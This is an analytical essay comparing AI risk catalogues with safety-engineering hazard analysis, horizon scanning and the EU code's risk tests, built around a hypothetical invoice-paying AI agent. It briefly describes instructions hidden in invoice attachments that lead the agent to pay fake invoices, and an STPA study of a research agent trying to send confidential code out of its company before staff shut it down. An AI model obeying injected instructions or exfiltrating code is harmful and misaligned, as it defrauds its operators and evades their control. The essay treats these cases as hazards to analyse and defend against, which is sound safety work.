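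| Shared problem | Emphasis in AI ethics | Emphasis in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Models that nobody can explain | Explanations that people affected by a decision can use | Monitoring and controlling what happens inside a model |
| Poor benchmarks | Fair outcomes | Performance, misuse and loss of control |
| Data that change after training | Whether a model stays fair | Whether a model keeps working |
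| Weak governance | Liability and accountability | Technical reliability |

One researcher assigned these subjects from titles and abstracts, and nobody checked the labels independently, so the map is approximate. It still shows that some research could serve both groups. A better method for explaining a model's decisions might help both a rejected loan applicant and an engineer looking for signs of deception. Adding deception to a list of risks could therefore draw more people to research that ethics researchers already want. A project on backdoor attacks would help the loan applicant much less.

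Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also used a language model to judge how each paper dealt with the other field, and classified 95.4% as "disengaged". They describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss tensions between the fields, but their scoring also applies the label to any paper that mentions the other field only in passing. A study of facial recognition, for example, has no particular reason to discuss reward tampering. Only 32 papers rejected the other field's approach outright, most of them from AI ethics.

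These figures make it unlikely that many researchers are leaving work on bias to study extinction, since the two groups mostly publish on their own subjects. The figures don't rule out competition for grants, jobs and students, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not study funding. Something closer to crowding out may be happening inside companies. Strauss and colleagues found that leading AI companies' published research increasingly concentrates on alignment and pre-release testing, while their attention to bias has declined. They attribute this shift to business incentives, which could have caused it without any published list of AI risks.

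None of these studies measured how AI researchers respond to a risk catalogue, and it is unclear whether any others have. A before-and-after count of papers would be hard to interpret. For example, the MIT repository added its frameworks on multi-agent risks when AI agents were already becoming fashionable, so any rise in multi-agent research since then could have several causes. A fairer test would be to feature six of twelve similarly obscure entries, chosen at random, in newsletters and talks, then count papers and grant applications on all twelve over the next five years. If the featured entries gained more, the researchers' earlier publications would help show which work, if any, they had given up.

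## How engineers generate, limit and close hazard lists

Safety engineers write long lists of things that could go wrong. They start from a model of one system, such as a chemical plant or a hospital's procedure for giving a drug, and search it part by part. The model limits the list to dangers that involve that system. Engineers also expect somebody to deal with each entry, whereas publishing an AI risk catalogue does not oblige anyone to act on its entries.

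Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads emailed invoices, matches each one to an order and tells the bank to pay. An employee must approve any payment above £5,000. Engineers have several methods for finding the hazards in such a system.

### Four ways to search one system

A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, starts from what the designers want the system to do. The payment agent, for example, should pay each genuine invoice once, in full and on time. IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), the international standard for the method, describes how a team from several disciplines examines a design using guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse", along with others for timing and order. The team combines each word with part of the design to find possible deviations from the intended behaviour.

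| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| No | The agent never pays a genuine invoice | A spam filter removes the email |
| More | The agent pays £4,500 instead of £45 | It misreads a decimal point |
| As well as | The agent pays a fake invoice along with the real ones | A criminal hides instructions in an attachment |
| Reverse | The agent pays a supplier that owes the company a refund | It treats a credit note as an invoice |
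| Early | The agent pays before the goods arrive | Nobody gave it access to delivery records |

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts of a system or the steps of a process. For each one, a team records how it could fail, why, and what would happen next. When the agent records a payment, for example, the bank's confirmation might arrive late. The agent would then treat the invoice as unpaid and pay it again. Teams usually score the failures afterwards to decide which to fix first.

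To build a fault tree, an engineer starts with one unwanted event and works back to its causes. Suppose the event is that the company pays a fake invoice for more than £5,000. The agent has to accept the invoice and the employee has to approve it, so the engineer joins these two failures with an AND. The agent might accept the invoice because a criminal has imitated a real supplier or because of hidden instructions, so the engineer joins these causes with an OR. If the agent accepts 1.2% of fake invoices because of imitation and another 0.8% because of hidden instructions, it accepts 2% in total. If the employee then approves 5% of those, the company pays 2% × 5%, or 1 in 1,000 fake invoices.

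The 5% has to be the employee's error rate on invoices that have already fooled the agent. An employee who reads only the agent's summary might approve half of them, and the company would then pay 1 in 100. Engineers can easily get this wrong if they assume that two safeguards fail independently.

A fault tree is also deliberately narrow. The *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) limits a tree to faults that contribute to the chosen event and that the analyst considers realistic, so the tree for fake invoices would not include double payments. NASA, which published the handbook, relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods until the Challenger accident led it to make more use of fault trees and numerical risk analysis.

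System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats accidents as the result of inadequate control. Leveson and Thomas (2018) stress in *STPA Handbook* that accidents can happen even when no part has failed. In one of their examples, engineers knew that the Mars Polar Lander's legs would produce false signals as they unfolded, but nobody had put this in the software's requirements. The software treated the signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

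*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) describes the method in four steps. Analysts define the losses and hazards they want to prevent, map who or what controls each part of the system, identify unsafe control actions, and work out how these could occur. In the payment system, one control action is the finance manager's instruction to suspend the agent. The manager might fail to give it while the agent is paying fake invoices, give it needlessly when urgent bills are due, give it too late, or lift the suspension too soon.

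The analysts then look for reasons. Perhaps the manager's screen shows completed payments but not suppliers' complaints, which go to another department. The manager sees nothing unusual and lets the agent continue. An engineer who looked only for broken parts could miss this, because the agent, the screen and the complaints desk are all working as designed.

### What a hazard log adds

Engineers keep track of the results in a hazard log. A useful log entry for double payments would contain four things that entries in AI risk catalogues usually lack:

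- **A boundary:** the entry covers this agent and its connection to this bank, but not the suppliers' own software.
- **An owner:** the head of payments is responsible for the hazard.
- **A control:** the bank refuses a second payment with the same invoice number.
- **A condition for closing the entry:** engineers send the agent 1,000 test invoices, delay the bank's confirmation each time, and find no double payments.

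Even with no errors in that test, the true error rate could be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The head of payments has to decide whether that is good enough given how many invoices the company pays, which could be 50 a month or 50,000. Closing the entry means that somebody has accepted the evidence, but the danger may remain. The entry should therefore stay in the log, and its owner should reopen it if the company changes banks or gives the agent a new model.

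These fields also make it harder to leave a hazard unattended, because an empty "owner" field is easy to spot. An AI risk catalogue without such a field can list "fraud" for years without anyone noticing that nobody is working on it. IEC's HAZOP standard has separate parts on recording the results, signing them off and assigning responsibility for follow-up.

A disadvantage of the boundary is that it excludes some harms. If the company dismisses its payments clerks because the agent is so fast, a log of payment errors will not include their lost jobs. The engineers could widen the boundary, but the head of payments probably couldn't do much about the clerks' prospects elsewhere.

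### How complete and repeatable the lists are

Two teams analysing the same system can list different hazards. In *Is failure mode and effect analysis reliable?*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2009) asked teams from two hospitals in the same British NHS trust to analyse the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. Both teams divided the process into five similar steps. Each listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists.

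Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate how many animals they have failed to catch. If the teams had searched independently and every failure had been equally easy to find, the estimated total would be 50 × 50 ÷ 17, or about 147. The teams found 83 different failures between them, which would leave about 64 that neither found. This estimate may be too low because both teams probably found the obvious failures, or too high because they may have described the same failure differently. Still, each team could easily have missed more than half of the failures.

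In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (2012), the same researchers compared the lists with incidents that staff had reported over three years. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of types that the teams had identified. Seven of the other nine involved doses that patients never received. This was the most commonly reported type of incident, yet neither team had listed it. A doctor who reviewed the results noticed other omissions, including allergy checks.

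A HAZOP team that applied the guide word "no" to the step "give the dose" would have found omitted doses almost at once. This is easy to say in hindsight, and the same team might have missed something else. Twenty-two incidents are also a small sample, and staff don't report everything that goes wrong. But the comparison suggests that reading the incident reports before declaring a list complete would be an easy improvement.

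The ecologists' calculation is hard to apply to AI risk catalogues, because many of the catalogues' sources probably repeat earlier lists. The overlap between two groups' lists would be informative only if the groups worked separately and didn't consult existing catalogues.

The length of a hazard list is a poor guide to danger, as is the length of an AI risk catalogue. *A Case Study on Improving Intensive Care Unit (ICU) Services Reliability* describes how teams in two hospitals used a version of FMEA on their intensive care units. One team listed 378 potential failures and judged 18 unacceptable. The other listed only 184 but judged 42 unacceptable, more than twice as many. The units were different, so this comparison does not test whether FMEA gives repeatable results.

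Lack of time also leaves some systems unexamined. In *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, staff who treated children and adolescents proposed 19 subjects for analysis over six months and completed eight. They abandoned seven because participants had no time, and three because the person in charge saw no need for an analysis. A hospital could therefore have thorough hazard lists for the eight subjects but none for the other 11.

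Leveson and Thomas argue that STPA is both more complete and cheaper than older methods. They report that in every comparison it identified all the causes found with FMEA, fault trees and HAZOP, and many more. However, they promote the method, and they refer readers to workshop presentations for the details. STPA analysts may have found more causes partly because they divided causes more finely.

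Their strongest evidence comes from systems that had already had an accident. In some cases the analysts did not know about the accident, and only those using STPA found its cause. Unlike a count of causes, a known accident gives researchers an answer to check the analysis against. To repeat this test fairly, independent researchers could give several teams each system's pre-accident design, assign the methods at random, and compare how often teams using each method found the cause.

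### When safety records become clutter

Organisations often respond to new hazards with new forms and procedures. Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, in *Safety clutter* (2026), credit Andrew Rae and colleagues with first describing, in 2018, how these can accumulate without making work any safer. Rae's team called this "safety clutter" and said it builds up when people duplicate checks, apply rules where the danger does not exist, or specify simple precautions in too much detail. Adding a safety task is usually easier than removing one, because an accident gives managers a reason to add tasks but they rarely have an occasion to review which ones have stopped being useful.

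For *Decluttering Safety* (2025), Lim, Lingard and colleagues interviewed 18 people from across the Australian construction industry. One described safety documents of 60 to 90 pages that nobody read, which had led companies to add a card on which workers assess the risks of a task before they start. Another described a firm that could track its vehicles in real time but still made drivers complete its old journey forms.

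Havinga and colleagues (2022), in *Should We Cut the Cards?*, tested such risk cards on a construction project with about 80 workers. Site managers enforced the cards for a period, then made them optional, then banned them, and finally made them optional again, while a researcher watched how the workers did their jobs. Workers completed an average of 101 cards a day under enforcement and about nine a day when the cards first became optional.

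The researchers found no evidence that the cards helped workers plan their tasks or made them more alert to hazards. Many workers filled in their cards before they reached the site, and some completed cards in the canteen had future dates. Usually only the writer read a card. Workers often said the cards were useful for other people or for riskier jobs, but did not find them helpful when they did those jobs themselves.

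This is good evidence that the cards had no large effect on how people worked at that site. It is weaker evidence about injuries, which the researchers did not use as a measure. They also acknowledge that very small changes would not have shown up in their data. The trial was too short to show whether people learn about hazards by filling in cards for years.

Defenders of safety records can reply that preventing injuries is only part of what safety work does for an organisation, as Rae and Provan argue in *Safety work versus the safety of work* (2019). Records can also support accountability and learning. If a criminal persuades the payment agent to send £40,000 to the wrong account, investigators will want to know whether the company had considered this risk, who chose the £5,000 approval limit, and on what evidence. The answers could help other companies that use similar agents.

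This is a strong argument for recording real decisions, but it does little to justify a card that a worker filled in the previous evening. Such a card does not show what the worker saw or did. It may help a company look careful, which Havinga and colleagues consider a likely reason the cards are still used. They also mention an official report on a 2013 death at a Colorado mine, which criticised the managers for relying on such cards as their main way of identifying hazards.

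Clearing out records has risks too. Lim and colleagues point out that nobody has properly tested what happens when organisations remove supposed clutter, some of which may be protecting people. Raheemy and colleagues add that researchers have not yet established that clutter causes serious injuries. The main argument against clutter is that it takes time from more useful precautions.

People who use a long AI risk catalogue as a reference work can skip the entries they don't need, but the catalogue could become clutter if a regulator required every company to respond to every entry. At ten minutes each, responding to 1,725 entries would take the company with the payment agent about 290 hours. Its staff would spend much of that time explaining why risks such as lethal autonomous weapons have little to do with an agent that pays invoices. In the same time, they could run a careful HAZOP and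 test the agent with fake invoices.

### Hazard analysis of AI systems

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to AI. In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), a study with practitioners, Rismani and colleagues examined how well safety engineering frameworks suit machine learning. Mylius (2025) reports in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* that a later study by Rismani and colleagues used case studies of narrow-purpose AI systems to show how unsafe control actions can lead to losses.

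Mylius applied STPA to a more capable system, an AI agent that does research for its developer and might try to send confidential code outside the company. The full list contained 18 hazards, and Mylius examined each of at least 24 control actions for the four ways it could be unsafe. Even one system and one kind of threat can therefore produce dozens of items. But each item is listed with the hazards and losses it could lead to, so an engineer who cares most about one loss can find the relevant items and leave the others for later.

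One unsafe control action was that staff might delay shutting the agent down after discovering an attempt to take code. Mylius traced this to commercial pressure to finish the research and to security staff's lack of authority to overrule research managers. Testing the AI model alone would not have revealed either cause. Many entries in AI risk catalogues describe the same pressures in general terms, such as "competitive dynamics" or "governance failure". The STPA version is more useful to the company because it identifies a specific decision and who would have to make it.

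Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that unstructured methods may miss. The analysis covered a published scenario, not a system in use, and Mylius compared the results with a safety argument whose authors had not intended it to be exhaustive. It therefore demonstrates well what STPA can produce, but not that STPA would find more than a well-run workshop given the same time. Leading AI companies mostly seemed to rely on workshops and internal discussions, and Mylius found that their safety frameworks described no systematic method for identifying hazards.

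On the effort required, Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers used STPA part-time for five months to study the reliability of a service. They identified defects and judged that finding them earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This is encouraging, but John Thomas, who co-wrote the STPA handbook, also co-wrote Google's account of the pilot, and it is easier to connect a defect with an incident after the incident has happened.

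STPA does not produce probabilities. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) draws on the numerical methods that engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft. Assessors sample the range of possible hazards, trace chains of causes forwards and backwards, and estimate the risk along each chain. They follow a workbook, in which they record their reasoning and uncertainty. For the payment agent, they could trace forwards from its access to a bank account to the losses it might cause, or backwards from a missing £40,000 to the ways the money might have left the account.

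Mylius thinks expert judgement without numbers may be the best approach for advanced AI, because data are scarce and some of the worst events have no precedent. The approach can differ between links in a chain. The company can estimate how often the agent accepts fake invoices by sending it a thousand of them, but it has no comparable way to estimate how often its managers would ignore a warning during a busy quarter. Numbers can also give false confidence. Leveson and Thomas describe a manufacturer that expected its aircraft batteries to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

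Mylius also suggests that language models could do part of the work, since STPA divides it into small, well-defined tasks, but cites other researchers who regard such uses as experimental. A company that generated 5,000 unsafe control actions overnight would still need people to decide which ones mattered, so language models would probably make hazards easier to list than to investigate, which would worsen the imbalance that Rae and colleagues identified between adding safety work and removing it.

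Mylius responds to worries about bureaucracy by recommending that analysts concentrate on the losses that matter most and keep the analysis "action-focused". That advice comes from the 2009 Nimrod Review, which examined the loss of a British military aircraft over Afghanistan and the safety case that should have helped prevent it.

### Entries that have no single system

All these methods are harder to use when an entry is not about a single system. Nobody designed the labour market to employ a particular number of payments clerks, so a HAZOP team would have no intended behaviour to compare with the result. An analyst could build a fault tree for "unemployment exceeds 10%", but job losses lead to further job losses, because people who lose their jobs spend less and other firms then dismiss staff. Leveson and Thomas say the older methods assume, among other things, that there are no such feedback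 loops.

| Field in a hazard log | Double payments by the agent | Job loss from AI | Concentration of power through AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | One agent and its bank connection | Many employers, industries and countries | Companies, governments and the institutions that check them |
| Owner | The head of payments | Employers and ministries, each for a small part | Often unclear, and some candidates may benefit from the problem |
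| Control | The bank refuses a repeated invoice number | Retraining, taxes or wage subsidies, with disputed effects | Competition law, courts and elections |
| Condition for closing | No double payments in 1,000 tests | None that everyone would accept | None that would last, because power can concentrate again |

STPA is the best candidate for such entries because it includes feedback, people and organisations. The STPA handbook has a chapter on organisational and social analysis, and Mylius suggests that an analysis could extend to regulators and suppliers of computing power. Mylius also describes a related method that investigators have used to study the Fukushima nuclear disaster and the 2008 financial crisis. Engineers might be able to map the control of a labour market in a similar way.

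But those investigators already knew which loss they had to explain. STPA analysts working before a loss occurs have to start with losses that the people affected agree are unacceptable. A call-centre worker who loses her job and a customer who gets cheaper service may disagree about whether anything has gone wrong. Concentration of power may also leave no one able to act as the hazard's owner. If a government uses AI to weaken the courts, an analyst can map which institutions could still restrain it, and the map might be very useful to them. But the government is taking away the authority they would need to own the hazard.

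Compilers of an AI-wide catalogue can still borrow from hazard analysis. They could use guide words to look for omissions, since these require only a description of the intended activity. For software that assesses benefit claims, "no" could lead them to consider people whose claims the software never processes, and "late" could lead them to consider correct payments that arrive after the claimant has been evicted. Compilers could also link each cause to the hazards and harms it leads to, as STPA analysts do, which would make double counting easier to spot.

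Owners and closing conditions are worth borrowing only for entries that are narrow enough. A labour ministry, for example, could list under "job loss" the possibility that trainee payments clerks can't find work once employers adopt AI agents. The ministry would own that entry and use payroll records to check whether firms with agents had cut trainee hiring more than similar firms without them. If hiring held up for three years, the ministry could close the entry, then reopen it when much better agents came on the market. "Job loss" would remain in the catalogue as a heading, without an owner or a closing condition.

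## How horizon scans cut long lists to short ones

A horizon scan is a structured search for emerging issues. The people who run one discard most of their list within months, whereas safety engineers keep a hazard in the log until somebody has dealt with it. Scanners can discard so much because they only want to warn others about a few developments that might soon matter and that hardly anyone is watching.

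The annual conservation scan led by William Sutherland of Cambridge University is one of the best-documented examples of a horizon scan. His team also compiled the 100 questions on biodiversity. Other researchers have used his procedure for bioengineering, and a funder could use it to shorten a catalogue of AI risks.

### From 96 issues to 15

Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues, in *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, describe the seventeenth scan in the series:

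1. **Submission.** Each of 26 scientists, practitioners and policymakers put forward two to five little-known issues that might affect conservation in the next five to ten years. They consulted about 700 people and submitted 96 issues.
2. **Screening.** The organisers removed six issues about current shifts in funding and merged two pairs of near-duplicates, leaving 88.
3. **Private scoring.** Each participant scored every issue from 1 to 1,000 for novelty and likely impact. The organisers used three versions of the list in different orders, so that tired participants would not all neglect the same issues. They then converted the scores to ranks.
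4. **A shorter list.** The organisers took the top-ranked issues and dropped those that more than 55% of participants had heard of. They also replaced one that raised ethical concerns and one that an earlier scan had covered. Participants could argue for keeping an issue that would otherwise go, and they saved one. This left 35.
5. **Investigation.** Each participant looked into four or five issues that somebody else had submitted, so about three people checked each one.
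6. **Discussion and rescoring.** The group met in September 2025, discussed each issue and scored it again. The 15 issues with the best median ranks made the published list.

The final 15 included the plastic cable that fibre-optic drones leave across battlefields in Ukraine, the effect of weight-loss drugs on demand for farmland, and three technologies that build on AI. The organisers noticed that participants had used generative AI to prepare two of the submissions. They gave both extra scrutiny, and neither reached the final list.

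Scoring in private makes it harder for participants to defer to a senior colleague. In the discussion that follows, anyone who knows an issue well can correct the others before they score it again.

### A list that starts again every year

The MIT AI Risk Repository grows with each release, but Sutherland's group makes a new list every year. Sutherland, Brotherton and colleagues published the sixteenth list in *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2025*, and the seventeenth has since replaced it. At 15 issues a year, the series would have covered about 255 issues by now, but a reader only has to look at the latest 15.

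An old subject can return if something about it has changed substantially. For instance, conservationists have worried about deep-sea mining for many years, and the 2026 list includes its possible effects on microbes that live around mineral deposits.

Starting a new list for each scan keeps it readable, but nobody on the panel is responsible for an issue after publication. An issue that gets steadily worse without any dramatic change may never appear again. A government or foundation that relies on scans therefore needs a separate record of earlier issues, and a catalogue works quite well for this.

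### What became of the first 15 issues

In 2009 Sutherland's group chose 15 issues for its first scan. In *Ten Years On*, Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence on each issue, tracked how often scientific papers and news articles mentioned it, and scored how much its importance had changed. Five had become much more important, including microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and the use of mobile phones to collect environmental data. Another six had developed moderately, one had had little effect, and three had not emerged.

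The success rate is therefore 5 out of 15 (33%) or 11 out of 15 (73%), depending on whether moderate development counts. Microplastics are the most impressive case. When Sutherland's group surveyed conservation organisations in 2010, 77% had not heard of the problem, so the panel was not just repeating common knowledge.

The test has weaknesses. Sutherland led both the original scan and the review, and several of the judgements were subjective. Counts of articles measure attention, which can rise without any increase in harm. It is also hard to say when a warning counts as early. Sutherland and colleagues' first scan gives the example of biofuels, whose environmental harms became widely known only after many people had promoted them. A panel could have flagged biofuels at any of three points, decades apart: when researchers developed the technology, when farmers planted the first commercial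 crops, or when campaigners began to recommend them.

The group now looks back at some ten-year-old issues in every scan. The latest review describes six issues from 2016 but does not rate how accurate each warning was. One was unregulated fishing in the central Arctic as the sea ice melts. An international agreement that took effect in 2021 bars such fishing for at least 16 years. The warning failed as a prediction, but it may have helped people act in time, although five Arctic states had already signed a declaration against such fishing in July 2015, before the 2016 scan came out. Sutherland and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell whether listing an issue changed what happened to it.

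Mongabay's *15 forces that could reshape conservation in the next 10 years* (2025) defends the scans as meant to improve preparedness, not accuracy. That aim is reasonable, but preparedness can be tested too. According to *Ten Years On*, conservation organisations became more aware of most of the 15 issues, and the share of organisations working on an issue rose for nine and fell for six. To find out whether the scan contributed to these changes, the reviewers would have needed to ask about similar issues that the panel had left out.

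### False alarms and misses

Looking back at the published issues reveals false alarms (warnings about things that turn out not to matter) but not misses (important developments that the panel rejected or never considered).

Health researchers have measured both. In *Assessing the accuracy of forecasting* (Simpson, Hyde and colleagues, 2004), experts judged how much impact new health technologies had made three to five years after the UK's main early-warning centre assessed them. The centre had flagged 71% of the technologies that proved important and correctly passed over 73% of the others. But only 14% of those it flagged proved important. The table uses an illustrative set of 120 technologies to show how these figures are related.

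| | Proved important | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 5 | 31 false alarms | 36 |
| **Not flagged** | 2 misses | 82 | 84 |
| **Total** | 7 | 113 | 120 |

Most warnings were false alarms because important technologies were rare. The centre still did much better than chance, since its 36 picks included five of the seven important technologies, while 36 random picks would have included about two. But the true detection rate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 36% to 92%. Simpson and colleagues point out that a warning may lead health services to limit a technology's use, which would make a good warning look like a false alarm.

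Five correct warnings are probably worth 31 false alarms if each false alarm takes a day of reading, but probably not if each leads to a five-year research programme.

For the conservation scans, the bottom row of such a table is unknown. Suppose that five of the 15 issues published for 2026 have become important by 2036. The panel also scored roughly 70 issues that it did not publish. If only three of those have become important, the panel chose very well. If 23 have, that is about a third, the same share as for the published issues, and the panel did no better than chance. The published list would look equally successful in both cases.

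Organisers could test a panel's choices by keeping the rejected issues and, ten years later, having people who don't know which issues were published judge the whole list. They would need to record why the panel rejected each issue, because an issue dropped for being well known should not count as a mistake if it later does harm. This test would not catch issues that nobody submitted. To find those, someone would have to check whether the decade's important developments were on the original list.

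### Following up warnings in health care

Health services can check their scans more easily than conservationists can because they look for something specific, such as a medicine that a company will soon want to sell. In England, scanners at the Innovation Observatory notify the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses medicines for the health service. *Closing the loop between horizon scanning and health technology assessment* (Khan, Gonzalez-Moral and colleagues, 2023) traced 693 such notifications from April 2017 to October 2021. NICE gave priority to 94% of them. By November 2021 it had published guidance on 70 and suspended or terminated work on 137, while most of the others were still in progress. It had returned 27 for further monitoring, usually because the scanners had submitted them too early.

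The 137 topics were suspended or terminated mainly because a company withdrew its licence application or decided not to send NICE any evidence. This often happened after the scanners had made their recommendation, so the topics were not necessarily bad choices. A scan of AI risks could go wrong in the same way if a developer cancelled a product that had worried the panel.

The English system also has a recipient who must decide what to do with each warning. Conservation organisations that read Sutherland's list are free to do nothing, as are readers of an AI risk catalogue.

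Spain's horizon-scanning programme has tried a similar check. Puñal-Riobóo, López-Loureiro and colleagues (2025), in *PD155 RedETS Horizon Scanning*, report that the programme identified 338 emerging technologies between 2016 and 2023. In a preliminary analysis of those found through the three main sources, 31% later received a full assessment, three years after the programme identified them. Three years' notice is useful to a hospital planning what to buy. But a full assessment doesn't mean that a technology mattered, and the scan may have prompted some of the assessments.

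Agencies can also compare their choices with another agency's. *PD156 Scanning The Right Horizons* (Ng, Ju and colleagues, 2025) compared technologies that Singapore's agency had assessed in depth with the top ten health technology trends chosen by its Canadian counterpart. This can expose an omission, but two agencies that read the same journals may make the same mistakes.

Scans are hard to compare because organisers describe their methods differently. *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies* (2026) notes that horizon scanning still has no standard for reporting how people find, select and prioritise new health technologies.

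### The reward for novelty

Novelty is the criterion that matters most to anyone using a scan to set research priorities. In *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014*, participants gave a score of 1 to any issue that was well known or unlikely to have much effect. Habitat loss, which everyone in conservation knows about, would therefore score the same as something obscure and harmless. The organisers of the 2026 scan likewise left out the recent cuts in conservation funding, which they describe as record-breaking, because the cuts were already happening and people were already discussing them.

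Excluding familiar issues is sensible for a warning system. Experts tend to favour the problems they know, so without this rule the list would probably contain climate change and habitat loss every year. But the rule would be a mistake for a funder deciding how to spend a whole budget. Applied to AI, it would exclude fraud with cloned voices and AI-generated sexual abuse material, while keeping obscure risks that might never cause harm.

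Novelty is also not the same as neglectedness, since a problem can be well known and still receive very little research. For example, several of the gaps that Jucker and colleagues found among the 100 conservation questions concern managing freshwater ecosystems. Participants in a scan would reject these questions as too familiar, though they may be among the best to fund.

Whether an issue counts as novel also depends on who is asked. If all 26 participants answered, an issue that 14 of them had heard of would pass the 2026 scan's 55% rule, and one that 15 had heard of would fail it. *A horizon scan of future threats and opportunities for pollinators and pollination* used a softer version, in which participants saw how many of the group had heard of each issue and could take this into account. The paper acknowledged that pollinator experts' knowledge was unlikely to match that of policymakers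 or other researchers. A scan by AI specialists would have the same problem. They might drop prompt injection from the list because most of them had heard of it, even if few of the officials who buy AI agents for hospitals knew what it was.

A funder could deal with this by reserving part of the budget, perhaps 10%, for issues from a scan and allocating the rest without rewarding novelty.

### Who is invited

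More than 10% of the 700 people consulted for the 2026 scan were from outside Europe, North America, Australia, New Zealand and Japan, but a large majority were probably still from those richer regions. The 26 participants, many of whom worked for British institutions, could choose only among the issues that reached them.

*Ten Years On* found little evidence that participants' expertise was related to the topics their scans identified, which is somewhat reassuring. Marine biologists, for example, apparently did not favor marine issues. But the comparison covers only participants, so it can't show what other people would have submitted.

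*A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* (Handley, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) describes a local scan in which 14 professionals from different sectors chose ten emerging issues for their own country. AI scans could likewise be run by particular groups, with separate panels of, say, engineers, benefits advisers and trade unionists. These panels would probably disagree a good deal, since the two hospital teams that analysed the same process listed mostly different failures.

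The way a panel combines its scores can also hide strong support from a minority. Suppose 12 of the 26 participants rank an issue first and the other 14 rank it twelfth. Its median rank is twelfth, the same as if all 26 had ranked it twelfth. Using medians prevents one enthusiast from pushing a pet issue onto the list. But medians are less suitable for a severe risk that only a few specialists understand, so the right to argue for an issue about to be dropped is an important safeguard.

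### Issues that nobody can check later

In *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering*, Wintle and colleagues (2017) used Sutherland's procedure with 27 participants and noticed that very broad issues tend to score higher than specific ones. Their example is "regulation of bioengineering", which includes a set of narrower issues and so seems more important than any of them. They therefore recommended framing issues at a similar level of detail. In a 2020 follow-up, Luke Kemp and colleagues recruited a larger and more international group of 38, and also ended with 20 issues.

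Broadly worded issues are also hard to prove wrong. The 2016 conservation scan listed artificial superintelligence, and Sutherland and colleagues now report that the issue has developed rapidly, citing conservationists' use of AI to identify species, process images and sound, and draw maps. AI has advanced enormously since 2016, but none of these uses involves superintelligence. The 2016 panel could have written a statement that was easier to check, such as "by 2025, most large conservation organisations will use AI to identify species". Sutherland and colleagues also report that people's use of testosterone has risen steadily this century, but they give no measurements of testosterone in rivers, the subject of the original warning.

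Government risk assessments tend to be more precise. The UK government's *Global biodiversity loss, ecosystem collapse and national security* defines ecosystem collapse and names South-East Asia's coral reefs among the ecosystems that could begin collapsing from 2030, which its authors call a "realistic possibility". British intelligence analysts use that phrase for a chance of roughly 40 to 50%. The assessment separately rates the analysts' confidence in this judgement as low. But "from 2030" has no end date, so healthy reefs in 2035 would not prove the assessment wrong.

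The UK's National Risk Register, the public version of a confidential government assessment, describes a specific scenario for each risk. Officials choose the "reasonable worst case", the worst version they consider plausible after excluding highly unlikely ones, and estimate its likelihood and impact. Unlike Sutherland's panel, they include familiar risks such as floods, because emergency planners still need to prepare for them. An entry on AI fraud could describe criminals using cloned voices to steal £50 million from 20,000 pensioners in a month. Banks and the police could plan for that scenario more easily than for a category as broad as "AI-enabled fraud".

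This rule leaves out the extremes. Suppose officials describe an AI failure with a 10% chance of causing £1 billion of damage, an expected loss of £100 million, but leave out a worse version with a 0.1% chance of causing £500 billion. The expected loss from the worse version is £500 million, five times as much. The reasonable worst case suits people deciding how many emergency generators to buy, but a research funder should also ask what the officials excluded.

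### Shortening a catalogue of AI risks

A panel could not apply Sutherland's procedure directly to a large AI risk catalogue. At two minutes per item, each participant would need about three hours to score 88 issues but about 57 hours to score 1,725 entries. Somebody would have to group the entries first, or ask each participant to pick a few.

A recent European project, BioAgora, started from an even longer list. Its *Research priorities for the long-term strategic research agenda for biodiversity* (2026) describes an AI-assisted analysis that found more than 8,000 research gaps in 87 key sources. An expert panel condensed them into 127 questions. Many of the gaps were presumably repeats, as in the MIT repository, so the panel may have merged far more gaps than it rejected.

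BioAgora then compared the questions with existing and planned EU-funded research and found that only 27% were substantially addressed. The comparison was indicative and excluded research funded from other sources, but it was valuable because it showed what researchers were already doing about each question. Sutherland's procedure lacks this step and records how many experts have heard of each question instead. A funder could make the same comparison for an AI catalogue using grant databases and companies' research programmes, starting with the 20 or 30 questions that a panel considered most promising.

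## Entry tests, risk matrices and priority scores

A horizon-scanning panel can publish its list of risks and let readers decide what to do about them. Regulators and AI companies need firmer rules for assessing risks, because once they list one, somebody has to test new models for it and may have to delay a release. These rules include entry tests, which a risk either passes or fails, and scores, which rank risks.

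### How the EU code arrives at four named risks

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers of the most capable models a way to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to look for "systemic" risks, which the Act defines as risks that are specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale.

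Signatories begin with five types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, and society as a whole. For each type, they list the risks their model could pose, drawing on past incidents and on a set of examples that includes privacy, the environment, concentration of power and child sexual abuse material. They then check each risk against the legal definition. Six further features count in favour of including a risk, such as how fast it could arise, how hard it would be to reverse, and whether a few people could cause disproportionate harm.

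Four risks skip this sifting, and signatories have to assess them for every model the code covers:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN):** the model makes such attacks or accidents much easier or much worse.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale, including on critical infrastructure.
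- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps somebody distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

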